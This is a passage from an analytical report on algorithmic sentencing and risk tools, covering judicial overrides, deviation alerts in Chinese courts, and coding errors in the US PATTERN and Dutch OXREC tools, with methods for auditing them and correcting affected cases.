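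About 61% of the parolees had a new arrest within three years. Harsh overrides were associated with a rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the calculation controlled for. Lenient overrides had no significant effect. In the calculation with the most controls, the 95% confidence interval for lenient overrides ran from a reduction of about 3.3 points to an increase of about 1.1, so a large rise in arrests is unlikely.

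The finding about harsh overrides is uncertain because officers chose whom to supervise more strictly, even though Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were assigned to officers at random. The parolees chosen had more convictions for violence than those for whom officers followed the algorithm, but they were also slightly older and had fewer previous arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose more dangerous people, so the true benefit of stricter supervision is probably larger than their estimate. But older people with fewer arrests may have been less likely to be arrested again anyway. Accounting for criminal history reduced the estimate from 8.0 to 6.0 points, and differences missing from the records might reduce it further.

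If the estimates are right, officers had to supervise between 13 and 19 people more strictly to prevent one from being arrested again. That may be a reasonable use of staff time, but the estimates don't show that longer sentences would work as well. Stricter supervision can involve more frequent contact with an officer and more help finding services while the parolee stays in the community. Prison keeps people from committing crimes outside while they are there, but it may make them more or less likely to offend afterwards.

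Stevenson and Doleac provide more relevant evidence about prison. They found that incarceration reduced new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing, but that period includes the time people spent locked up. They also compared people who went to jail or prison with people who stayed out, so their results can't show whether twelve months prevents more crime than ten, which the magistrate in *Denis* would have needed to know.

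### Harsh and lenient overrides compared

Only the Georgia study measures what happened after harsh and lenient overrides separately, and it found that the lenient ones reduced supervision with little apparent harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, bail judges who were running again became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, which also suggests that the lenient overrides they had temporarily given up weren't doing much harm.

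The evidence for harsh overrides is more mixed. In Georgia they may have prevented arrests, but in the randomised trial the score was already too harsh, so overriding it upwards would usually have made matters worse. The bail judges who noticed aggravating circumstances made useful harsh overrides, while those who worried about out-of-state addresses made bad ones. An unnecessary meeting with a parole officer is a nuisance, but an unnecessary year in prison is a grave injustice, so anyone who gives extra weight to harsh errors should demand much better evidence for overrides that add prison time.

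Black defendants often did worse when officials used their discretion. In Georgia, officers made harsh overrides for about 13% of Black parolees and 9% of white ones. These figures were calculated from the published averages and do not adjust for criminal history. Lenient overrides were equally common for both groups, at about 15%. In Virginia, the difference was partly in leniency. Among offenders who scored above the cutoff, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders than white ones. The Kentucky bail decisions mentioned earlier show a similar pattern, according to Albright (2023).

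Following the algorithm more closely wouldn't necessarily reduce racial disparities. Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed them. But among the judges who responded to it most, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and these judges were also more lenient towards white offenders with the same score. A court should therefore compare both the recommendations and the overrides by race, because either can cause a disparity.

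### How far the findings carry over to recommended sentences

Virginia's tool is the closest of the four to software that recommends a sentence, but it mainly advised judges on whether to imprison someone, not for how long. Its results cast doubt on whether judges will follow advice that conflicts with their own view of justice. They can't show whether a judge who changed a recommended 27 months to 13 would improve the sentence.

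Bail judges predict how a defendant will behave over a fairly short period, so researchers can evaluate their overrides by checking what the defendant then does. A sentencing judge who reduces a term because the offender returned the stolen jewellery isn't making a prediction. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm therefore doesn't carry over to sentencing. The large differences between judges probably carry over, because sentencing judges also have to decide which unrecorded facts matter.

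All four studies examined overrides in general, while the check on outliers is meant to catch a small number of serious mistakes. Suppose judges override 3,000 of 10,000 recommendations. In 150 cases they correct a gross error and bring the sentence nine months closer to the right one, but in the other 2,850 they move it half a month further away. The corrections remove 1,350 months of error and the other overrides add 1,425, so the average override does slight harm even though the judges are very good at correcting gross errors.

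If a court with these results allowed overrides only for flagged recommendations, it would prevent many of the small mistakes, but it would also stop a judge from reducing the courier's ten months, because that recommendation would not be flagged.

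## Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

In some Chinese courts, software checks the sentence that a judge has drafted, whereas in the arrangements described so far, a person checks the sentence that software recommends. If the draft is far from the software's prediction, the software issues a deviation alert, and the judge may have to explain the difference to a superior.

Alerts can expose unusually harsh or lenient judges, but they also make judges justify departing from the software's figure even when that figure is wrong.

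### From the case file to the court's leaders

Systems differ from court to court, so the steps below combine several accounts. Suppose the threatened courier from the earlier example is on trial in a Chinese court.

The software first extracts facts from the electronic case file. In Shanghai, the High People's Court and the company iFlyTek developed the 206 System, which analyses the facts of criminal cases and proposes a range of sentences, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that the system uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. The Malaysian form has only about six. We assume here that none of the 206 System's variables covers threats.

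The next step is to find similar cases. Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024), in *Regional Differences in Judicial Justice*, cite 2020 guidance that limits the search to judgments of the Supreme People's Court and of courts in the same province. The courier's reference set will therefore reflect local practice, whereas a defendant in Kuala Lumpur receives a recommendation based on cases in Borneo. But the normal sentence can then vary by province. Jiang and Sun found that judges in richer regions treat offences involving the same amount of money more leniently.

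Close matches can be scarce even in a large database. *Sentencing Prediction Based on Judges' Collective Experience* (Bai Jianjun, 2016) examined more than 140,000 cases of causing a traffic accident and found over 8,000 combinations of sentencing factors, an average of about 17 cases per combination. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences the software should ignore. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which summarizes fieldwork and documentary research, reports that internal court authorities often make that decision.

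The software calculates from similar cases that the courier should receive ten months, but the judge, who has heard about the threat, drafts a sentence of three months. *The Judge Under Panoptic View* (Fan Chuanming, 2024) describes systems that compare a draft judgment with a model built from similar cases and send an alert if there is a "major deviation". The alert helps the court's president and division heads supervise the judge. According to Luo, some platforms also propose a correction, and judges must justify the deviation to court leaders before proceeding.

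Court leaders have considerable power over judges. In *The Operating System and Institutional Logic of Trial Management*, Fan describes how courts control their judges by monitoring each stage of a case, reviewing decisions in advance and assessing the judges' work afterwards. Since 2023, the courts have promoted a form of advance review in which leaders read and check judgments. The assessments affect judges' promotions and bonuses.

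A leader who reads the courier's file carefully may well approve the three months. But the judge could avoid the discussion by changing the draft to eight months, if that is close enough to ten to stop the alert. If she knows roughly where the limit is, she may write eight months from the start. Fan describes "silent" management, in which the software stays in the background as long as the judge conforms. A court could therefore record very few alerts because its judges rarely depart from past practice, or because they have learned to avoid alerts.

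The judge's draft is also a poor substitute for the provisional sentence in the burglary audit. Luo says that judges have to search for similar cases before they rule, so the judge has probably seen what other offenders received before she writes down any number. If so, agreement between her draft and the expected sentence is little independent support for either.

### Systems in use, plans and general supervision

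Chinese courts have experimented with sentencing software since 2006, when a district court in Shandong introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. Official plans for such systems can easily be mistaken for evidence that courts use them, and many alerts do not concern sentence length.

Software that suggests similar cases is widespread. Fan cites official figures showing that 3,256 courts had it by the end of 2021. There is no comparable count for sentencing alerts. Luo's research indicates that some courts use deviation alerts, but Luo covers judgments in general and doesn't say how many of the alerts concern sentences. In 2024, Xiao Kai and two other judges from a Shanghai district court proposed in *From Empirical Rationality to Digital Rationality* that deviation warnings be added to the platforms that suggest similar cases. Their proposal implies that not every such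 platform already had them.

In a procurement paper for *Shanghai "Digital Court" (Phase II)*, from 2025 or later, the city's courts sought software modules that would suggest a range of sentences for dangerous driving, obstructing officials and assaulting police officers. For the last two offences, the software would also warn of the risk of a public reaction, which has little to do with the sentences similar offenders have received.

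The paper also calls for 12 models to catch specific mistakes in criminal cases, such as a judge forgetting to impose a fine or to deduct time already spent in custody. Another 11 would promote consistency in matters such as suspended sentences for intentional injury. The two groups need different evidence. A court can confirm a forgotten deduction from the custody record, without a reference set, but it can't confirm from that record that a sentence should have been suspended.

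Other platforms supervise case handling in general. According to Fan, a court system in Taizhou monitors 60 risk indicators and issues red, yellow and blue warnings. *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) describes a platform in Yibin, Sichuan, that lets each court decide in advance which kinds of cases to flag. The software can freeze a case until the court president allows it to continue. That power would make a sentencing alert very hard to ignore, but Papagianneas doesn't say that the platform compares sentences.

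| System | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 206 System, Shanghai | Proposes a range of sentences | In use |
| Similar-case software | Finds past judgments | In use in 3,256 courts by the end of 2021 |
| Deviation alerts | Compare a draft judgment with past ones | In use, but the number of courts is unknown |
| Shanghai modules for three offences | Suggest a range of sentences | Procurement plan |
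| Hongkou district judges' warning system, Shanghai | Would add deviation alerts to similar-case software | Proposal |
| Yibin and Taizhou platforms | Supervise the handling of cases | In use, according to the courts |

Courts' descriptions of their own systems deserve some caution. In *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, Papagianneas (2023) draws on officials' reports about model projects and says he doesn't examine how judges use the platforms.

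### An unpublished threshold

A search found no published threshold for deviation alerts, such as a percentage or a number of months. Official documents have encouraged the practice without specifying one. In 2018, a Supreme People's Court opinion on judicial responsibility called for software to monitor deviations in trial results. The account of "major deviation" that Fan cites doesn't define "major". The Shanghai procurement paper gives a minimum similarity score of 70 for the cases its software would show judges, but that score determines which cases enter the comparison, not how far a sentence may depart from them.

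The meaning of an alert depends on the threshold. One court might send an alert when a draft sentence differs from the predicted sentence by more than 20%, while another allows 50%. If the software predicts ten months and the judge drafts thirteen, only the first court sends an alert. Outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell whether a court questions a handful of extreme sentences or a third of all drafts. They also can't check whether harsh and lenient drafts receive equal scrutiny, or whether the court has quietly made the threshold stricter.

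Even if the threshold were published, researchers would still need the draft sentence, the expected sentence, the judge's explanation and the leader's decision to estimate how many sound sentences a court changes for each mistake it corrects. If a judge first drafts a sentence of three months and the final sentence is eight, the published judgment shows only the eight.

### What the Shanghai figures can tell us

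Chinese prosecutors propose sentences to the court. In data that Wu and Lin obtained from Shanghai's prosecution service, judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences proposed with AI support and 65.6% of those proposed without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

The difference of about ten percentage points may mean that the software improved the proposals. A prosecutor who can see what similar offenders received is less likely to ask for something unusual. But the same difference could appear if prosecutors used the software mainly in easier cases. Suppose judges accept 85% of proposals in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 74% of the AI-supported cases were simple and only 45% of the others were, the acceptance rates would be about 76% and 66%, even though the software had no effect on them.

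Conformity is another possible explanation. The 206 System assists both prosecutors and judges, so one mistake can influence both. If the burglar's form listed one conviction twice, the prosecutor might propose 27 months and the judge might get the same figure from the system. Her acceptance would count towards the 75.8%, although neither had noticed the duplicate. A judge who expects an alert if her sentence falls outside the usual range has another reason to accept the recommendation.

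Wu and Lin's fieldwork makes this explanation more plausible, at least for prosecutors. Those who saw the system's number first found it very hard to depart from, even when the details of the case might have justified it. This resembles the anchoring in the experiments described earlier, but these were professionals handling real cases. Fieldwork alone can't establish how many months the number added or removed.

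The system's prediction also affects negotiations with defendants. Under China's plea leniency system, defendants who admit guilt can receive a lighter sentence, and Wu and Lin report that such cases make up 87% of criminal cases. A prosecutor may tell a defendant that the system predicts three to five years and offer to recommend three in return for a guilty plea. If the right range was two to three years, this offer is no concession, because three years is the top of that range. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it, so it is hard for them to object.

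To separate the explanations, Shanghai could randomly choose which cases prosecutors handle with AI support. Judges who don't use the system could then assess the proposals without knowing which had AI support. If they still accepted more of the AI-supported ones, easier cases and pressure from alerts would be unlikely explanations. Even then, the result would only measure agreement between prosecutors and judges. Zhou Guangquan (2020) argues in *Sentencing Practice and Its Future Direction* that the only test of a sentence is whether it fits the offender's responsibility, not how precise proposals are or how often judges accept them.

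### The case for alerts and the case against

Officials support alerts largely for the sake of consistency. In 2017, Cui Yadong, then president of Shanghai's High People's Court, argued that AI would make the courts more just, efficient and authoritative. Jia Yu's *On Digital Courts* (2024) praises continuous quality checks and risk alerts but insists that judges must still make the decisions. Wu and Lin's data give these claims some support, since the 206 System appeared to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent. Wu Yuhao, whose study of Beijing judges is described above, would respect the discretion of judges who stay close to their colleagues' collective practice and correct those who depart from it substantially.

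Alerts may also help control corruption. A judge who takes a bribe to give a very short sentence has to draft an unusual judgment, which a superior can then question. But a judge who knows how to avoid an alert could still take a bribe for a sentence at the bottom of the normal range, or falsely record a confession so that the software predicts a shorter sentence.

Supervisors can also influence cases improperly. In Yibin, judges had resisted supervision because they wanted to try cases independently, while senior officials worried that supervising them would look like illegitimate interference. The platform records each step, including guidance that leaders used to give informally. This record could expose an improper instruction if someone outside the chain of command can read it.

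Luo thinks the balance has moved too far towards control. One provincial court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo argues that judges in China have long lacked independence and are now also losing the autonomy they had in routine cases. He warns that they may start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it. Papagianneas adds that automated supervision makes it easier for the authorities to find cases they want to intervene in.

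Other critics object to the standard itself. Fan fears that consistency with policy will replace coherent legal principles. Wang Yijue (2025), in *The Substantive Approach to Sentencing Standardisation in the Age of AI*, points out that an accurately predicted sentence may still be unjust, and worries that judges will come to follow software meant to assist them. If past courts punished an offence too severely, alerts will discourage judges from correcting this.

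The main official guidance is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Fields* (2022). Under Article 5, AI must never replace a judge's decision, however advanced it becomes. Its output may serve only as a reference, and users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. The judge remains responsible for the decision.

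Article 10 of the same opinion encourages deviation alerts as a tool for managing courts, and lists them alongside the prevention of corruption. On paper, this is compatible with Article 5, which allows AI output to serve as a reference for supervision as well as for judging. A judge may have the right to close the similar-case software, but the opinion doesn't say that she can stop her superior from receiving an alert about her draft. In practice, if she must answer an alert before the case can proceed, it constrains her much more than advice would.

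Press reports suggest that the right to decline was weak from the start. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that judges had to consult AI and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. Chen reports in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court said AI had a role in every verdict. These reports seem to date from about the same year as the opinion, which may have been meant to loosen such requirements. But in Luo's more recent account, judges still justify deviations to their leaders.

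Article 6 of the opinion requires that the "relevant responsible" bodies be able to explain, test and verify AI systems, but it doesn't expressly give defendants access. The courier's lawyer might never learn that the software predicted ten months, or that the judge had first written three.

### A normal range that can shrink

Alerts can also change the standard that triggers them. If a judge moves an unusual sentence closer to the average after an alert, the revised sentence may later join the past cases used for comparison. Those cases then vary less than the judges' own views did, so a threshold based on their variation becomes stricter and more drafts count as outliers.

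A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose judges' draft sentences for similar offences follow a bell curve with an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. A judge who gets an alert always moves the sentence just inside the limit. Each year's final sentences replace the previous reference set, while the judges' own views stay the same.

| Threshold | Normal range at first | Drafts with alerts at first | Normal range eventually | Drafts with alerts eventually |
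|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 12 to 36 months | 5% | About 13 to 35 months | 6% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 15 to 33 months | 13% | About 17 to 31 months | 23% |
| 1 standard deviation | 18 to 30 months | 32% | Shrinks towards 24 months | Nearly all |

The range hardly changes with a threshold of two standard deviations, but it keeps shrinking with a threshold of one. All the final sentences then lie within one standard deviation of the average, so the next standard deviation is smaller and the next range is narrower. After three years, the software would flag any draft sentence outside about 21 to 27 months, which would be 63% of drafts. An outsider who doesn't know a court's threshold can't tell which outcome to expect.

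The process is slower in practice than in the model, because courts usually keep old cases in their databases. Leaders also approve some deviations. If they approved the courier's three months and the sentence entered the reference set, the range would widen slightly. But judges may respond more readily to alerts about lenient drafts, for instance because they fear blame. The average sentence would then rise as the range narrowed, without anyone having decided to make sentences harsher.

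This could happen, but no study found so far measures whether a Chinese court's reference set has narrowed. Bai's research shows how much the choice of cases matters. He raised the predictability of sentences from 51.1% to 73.4% by limiting the spread of the cases in his sample. That may help to build a prediction model, but a court that used the same sample to evaluate its judges would start with a normal range narrower than the range of sentences they actually impose.

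A court could prevent some of the feedback by calculating its threshold from sentences passed before alerts began, though these would gradually become outdated. It could also save each judge's original draft and use that in the reference set instead of the revised sentence. This would work only if judges drafted honestly, and a judge who expects to have to defend a three-month sentence to the court president may never put it in the draft.

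## Errors that repeat across many cases

A judge who reviews one recommendation can't see that the software has made the same mistake in a thousand others. Suppose a fault makes every recommendation for drug offences 15% too low, so an offender whose recommendation should be 24 months gets 20.4. If comparable sentences mostly lie between 11 and 50 months, no outlier test will flag 20.4. The judge may find the recommendation slightly lenient, but she probably thinks the same of many sound ones.

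The reference set can also shift with the error. If judges followed every recommendation and the designers retrained the software each year on the latest sentences, the typical recommendation would fall from 24 months to 20.4, then 17.3, then 14.7. If judges gave the recommendation only a third of the weight and their own view stayed at 24 months, they would eventually impose about 22.3 months on average, and the software would recommend about 19. In both cases, the recommendation stays 15% below the latest average, so it looks no more unusual than it did in the first year.

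Two risk tools, one American and one Dutch, have had faults that affected many people at once. Both tools can influence how long someone spends in prison, though neither recommends a sentence.

### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 lets federal prisoners earn credits towards early release by taking part in programmes, but only if they have a minimum or low risk of reoffending. The Bureau of Prisons rates that risk with PATTERN, which adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and misconduct in prison. Each sex has its own two scales, one for reoffending in general and one for violence.

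The Act also requires an annual review of the tool. In August 2020, about seven months after staff began using PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants to carry it out. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes errors in the developers' data, in the printed scoring instructions and in the scores that staff calculated by hand.

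The developers had calculated the weights from wrongly coded records. They counted everyone who took part in a programme as having completed it, and they counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. When the consultants corrected the records and repeated the calculation, 37 of the 60 weights changed. The consultants and the Bureau's researchers then independently rescored the people in prison on 28 November 2020. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level, and just over 4% of each group crossed the cutoff that determines who can receive credits.

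The scoring instructions also contained four typing errors, which pushed scores in different directions.

| Scale | Item | Printed | Correct | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, violent | Time since last serious incident | 0, 2, 4 or 6 points | 0, 1, 2 or 3 points | Too high |
| Women, general | Time since last serious incident | 0, 1, 2 or 3 points | 0, 2, 4 or 6 points | Too low |
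| Women, violent | Criminal history | 0 to 20 points | 0 to 10 points | Too high |
| Men, general | Limit for minimum risk | Below 11 points | Below 9 points | Too low |

Staff also made scoring mistakes. When the Bureau's researchers recalculated everyone's rating by computer, more than 20% of the results differed from what staff had recorded. Staff had entered only the final risk level in the database, not the total or the points for each item, so the researchers had to check a sample of paper forms to find out why. Most mismatches came from complicated items, such as counting misconduct reports.

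*Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (2022), from the American public radio station WUNC, reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk category. No official source found so far confirms this number. If it refers to the roughly 11% whose risk level changed, it implies a prison population of about 130,000, and the number with the wrong eligibility for credits would be closer to 5,500.

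Staff could hardly have noticed the coding errors, which were in data they never saw. Staff who carefully followed the printed instructions would all have reached the same wrong score. The developers' accuracy tests did not reveal a problem either. The faulty version ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% for the corrected version.

The Bureau corrected the instructions and reassessed 1,745 people whose risk level the typing errors had changed. The corrected weights first needed consultation and the attorney general's approval, so prisoners meanwhile kept receiving ratings based on weights that the government knew were wrong. The pandemic had interrupted the programmes through which prisoners earn credits, which reduced the harm. In August 2021 the Bureau automated the scoring and planned to update each person's score at their next scheduled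 review.

### OXREC in the Dutch probation service

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 its staff have used OXREC, a tool developed at Oxford University, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. For reoffending in general, a chance below 30% counts as low risk and one above 50% as high. Staff used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

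*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), an investigation by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found that the service had never used OXREC correctly. Its software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which made the risk estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when it predicted reoffending in general. In a model of this type, that lowers a drug user's predicted rate of reoffending by about 6%. An estimate that should have been 51% would come out at just under 50%. The person would move from high risk to medium, and the score would not look suspicious.

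A third fault did no harm, but only because the formulas were swapped. The software treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had spent no time there, so the swap gave them the correct formula. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

The service had also left out two facts that the original tool used. It omitted migration background to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness because the Dutch data didn't include it. The software therefore treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, which made the estimates too low for people with conditions such as psychosis.

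To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the correct model and the service's version.

| Risk category | Reoffending in general | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are percentages of combinations, not of people. A very rare combination counts as much as a common one, so we can't multiply 43,500 by 21% to get the number of people misclassified each year. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the 21% up to "approximately a quarter". The simulation also counted the omission of migration background as an error, although the service had omitted it deliberately. We can more safely say that nearly everyone's percentage was somewhat wrong, that most were too low, and that an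 unknown number of people received the wrong category.

The service could have found the swap by recalculating a few scores, because the formulas were public. But nobody was responsible for maintaining the tool, the software tests were inadequate, and the service never repeated the validation it had commissioned before the launch. Staff saw the percentage but not the weights used to calculate it, and they often don't learn whether the people they assess reoffend. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was no more reliable than a coin toss. Checking a person's form against the file wouldn't have revealed the error, because the answers on the form could all be right.

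Staff agreed with OXREC in 78% of cases. They agreed in 82% of cases with three other tools, which the service uses for sexual offences and in which the inspectorate found no programming errors. The tools are too different for an exact comparison, but staff evidently didn't disagree much more often with a tool that had swapped formulas than with tools that worked as intended.

The inspectorate told the service about its findings in July 2025. The service fixed the swap that autumn and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. According to the justice ministry's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), staff would check one another's assessments until the service had verified all of the software. When asked in parliament why the pause had taken so long, the responsible minister replied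 that staff first needed new working arrangements (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026).

The Dutch government has not re-examined past cases, arguing that the advice always rested on human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the minister said he knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably caused an unjustly heavier punishment. This is weak reassurance because the inspectorate had not examined how the scores affected advice or sentences.

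The government is right that it can't reconstruct a probation officer's reasoning. But if the service kept the answers on the forms, it could recalculate the scores and list the people whose category was wrong. An obvious place to start would be the 97 published judgments the inspectorate found that mention an OXREC estimate.

### Checks on the whole system

The most direct check is to recalculate recommendations with separately written software, using the published formula and the original records. This would have exposed the swapped Dutch formulas and the American typing errors. The test cases should include people just on either side of every boundary, such as those with five and seven months in prison. But recalculation would not have found the coding errors in PATTERN, because the formula itself was wrong. The consultants needed the developers' data and code to find those errors.

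Comparing results by offence and group can reveal a fault even if nobody knows where to look for it. In the 15% example, a court could compare each recommendation with the sentences judges imposed on similar facts before it adopted the software. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 months, a shortfall of 3.6 months in one case could easily be ordinary variation. Across 400 drug cases, the standard error of the average is 10 ÷ √400 = 0.5 months, so an average shortfall of 3.6 months is about seven standard errors and can't plausibly be chance. Random samples of unflagged recommendations are less useful here, because a reviewer would still see one ordinary-looking recommendation at a time.

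A court that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The PATTERN consultants ran 48 tests for racial and ethnic differences in the corrected tool and found 28 statistically significant results. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three. For example, PATTERN overestimated general reoffending by 6% to 7% for Black women relative to white women, and underestimated it by 12% to 15% for Native Americans. With samples this large, even small differences are statistically significant, so a court should also consider how large the differences are.

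Charts over time can show when a problem began. A court could plot each month's average difference between drug recommendations and the old sentences, and investigate any month more than three standard errors from the usual level. With 100 drug cases a month, a new fault that shortens recommendations by 3.6 months would be flagged within two months about 92% of the time. With only ten cases a month, flagging it would take more than two and a half years on average. For rare offences, a running total of the differences would work better, because a small monthly shortfall would add up until it was visible.

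A chart that begins when the software is introduced can't show a fault that was there from the start. OXREC's formulas were already the wrong way round in 2018, so a chart of its scores could have stayed flat for seven years. The baseline has to come from earlier sentences or from a correct recalculation. Charts are better at showing gradual changes. PATTERN did not detectably overestimate general reoffending among Black men released in 2014 and 2015, but it overestimated it by 2% for those released in 2016 and by 3% for those released in 2017.

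PATTERN's annual review found its errors within about a year of the tool's introduction, while OXREC's errors lasted seven years. Two tools are too few to prove that legally required audits work, but probably no one else would have checked the developers' code. The National Institute of Justice has since published a fourth review of PATTERN. European law does not yet require as much of OXREC. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but most of the duties apply only from August 2030 because the service was already using it.

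### A fault or a shared prejudice?

Override records can also reveal a fault if they include the direction of each override. The 78% agreement rate for OXREC doesn't show whether the staff who disagreed thought the risk was higher or lower. Suppose a court finds that 75 out of 100 overrides for drug offences made the sentence harsher, while overrides for all other offences were evenly split. If harsher and more lenient overrides were equally likely, the chance of at least 75 out of 100 going the same way would be less than one in a million. Either the software is too lenient on drug offences or the judges are too harsh on them.

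The court should first recalculate the overridden recommendations. If they rise towards the sentences the judges imposed, the judges had noticed a real fault. If they stay the same, the formula may still lack a relevant fact, so the court should read the judges' reasons. If thirty judges each mention that the offender sold to children, the formula probably lacks a field for that fact. A stock phrase such as "seriousness of the offence", pasted into thirty cases, doesn't help the court identify what is missing.

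To test for prejudice, the court can give judges files from closed cases without any recommendation and change only a detail that should make no difference, such as the offender's nationality.

| Evidence | Suggests a fault | Suggests prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recalculation | Recommendations move towards the judges' sentences | Recommendations stay the same |
| Timing | Overrides begin after a software update | Judges were harsher to the group before the software arrived |
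| Closed files that differ only in nationality | Sentences are similar | Sentences differ |

The two causes can occur together. Suppose the faulty software recommends 20.4 months for a group of foreign drug offenders, the correct figure is 24, and judges impose 27 on average. Of the 6.6 months they add, 3.6 correct the fault and the other three need another explanation. If the same judges impose 24 months on citizens with the same recorded facts, prejudice is a strong possibility. A court that repaired the software without investigating further would leave the extra three months in place.

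An even split doesn't prove that the software is sound. If judges don't notice a 15% shortfall, they won't override it in either direction.

### Suspension, correction and notice

Once a court confirms a serious fault, it should stop showing judges the affected recommendations. The software automatically inserted OXREC's percentage and category into every report, and removing a number known to be wrong shouldn't depend on redesigning the rest of the work. The Dutch minister may still be right that staff needed months to prepare for working without OXREC. Suspension is harder to justify if the fault is small and judges would do worse without the tool. The court could then state the size and direction of the error beside each recommendation until it fixes the software.

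The court should then correct the software and retest all of it, including the parts that seemed to work. Repairing one error can activate another, as OXREC's six-month fault shows. Different people should run the tests separately, as the consultants and the Bureau's researchers did when they rescored the prison population and got the same results.

Next, the court should rerun past cases and notify everyone whose recommendation changes materially, because offenders otherwise have no way of knowing that they have grounds to complain. The notice should include the old and new figures and explain how to get legal help. The Dutch ministry's plan covers verification, governance and possible discrimination, but not notice to the people the service had assessed.

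Correcting a risk category is much simpler than correcting a sentence. The Bureau of Prisons could reassess 1,745 people because it assesses prisoners regularly. It could also give credits retrospectively to anyone who completed a programme while wrongly rated high risk, though that wouldn't help someone who never enrolled because he expected no credit.

A wrong recommendation doesn't always lead to a wrong sentence. Suppose a fault added nine months to the recommendations in 600 burglary cases. If judges gave the recommendation a third of the weight on average, their sentences would be three months too long on average, but some judges may have added all nine months and others none. If a judge wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation, there is some evidence of how much the recommendation changed her decision. Otherwise the court has to rely on her recollection, as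 it did in *Loomis*.

The court could hold 600 hearings, starting with people who are still in prison and close to release. Taking three months off every sentence would be faster, but it would give some offenders a reduction they don't need and others too little. A sensible compromise is to take the three months off immediately and let anyone who thinks he lost more than that ask for a hearing. The state should bear the burden of proof at the hearing, because it chose the software and kept the records.

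### Sentences that were too lenient

To correct a sentence that was too short, a court would have to send someone back to prison, or keep him there longer, because of a mistake the state made. Many legal systems make it much harder to increase a final sentence than to reduce one. The offender may have finished his sentence, found work and reasonably believed that his punishment was over. If a software fault could reopen a sentence, no sentence would be final, and prosecutors would have a reason to look for faults after every unpopular decision.

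There is a reasonable case for reopening sentences that were too short. An offender sentenced the week before the repair gets 20.4 months, while one sentenced the week after gets 24 for the same crime. Victims may also reasonably feel that they have lost something. The problem could be common, too. In the Dutch simulation, about two thirds of the wrong categories for general reoffending were too low, so a court that only reduced sentences would leave most errors of that kind uncorrected.

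Even so, 3.6 months is too small a difference to justify a second sentencing hearing for someone who did nothing to cause the error. The argument for a second hearing is much stronger if the offender caused the error, for instance by giving a false name that hid his previous convictions.

Authorities can still use the corrected risk score in decisions they haven't yet made, such as whether to grant parole or how closely to supervise someone on probation. This doesn't lengthen the sentence, but it may delay a prisoner's release, so he should see the new score beforehand and have a chance to dispute it.

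The lenient sentences will also remain in the court's database. If the designers train the repaired software on them, it will still learn to recommend short sentences for drug offences, even though the original fault is fixed. The court should therefore record which version of the software produced each recommendation, so that the designers can leave the affected cases out of the training data.

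## How appeal courts correct human sentences, and how far the model carries over

An offender who thinks a sentence is too long can ask a higher court to reduce it, and in many countries the prosecution or a government lawyer can ask for an increase. The higher court usually leaves the original sentence in place unless the error is serious, even if it would have chosen a different sentence itself. This practice is called deference.

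### Two steps in the American federal courts

Federal judges in the United States once had to sentence most offenders within a range set by guidelines. The range often depended on facts that only the judge had found, such as the quantity of drugs involved. In *United States v Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*, the Court therefore interpreted the guidelines as advisory. A judge must still calculate the range but may sentence outside it, and an appeal court decides whether the sentence is reasonable.

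*Rita v United States* (2007) allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within a correctly calculated range is reasonable. Some do, and others have declined. The sentencing judge may not presume this, because she has to decide for herself whether the range suits the case. A court that uses sentencing software could sensibly apply the same rule to its recommendations.

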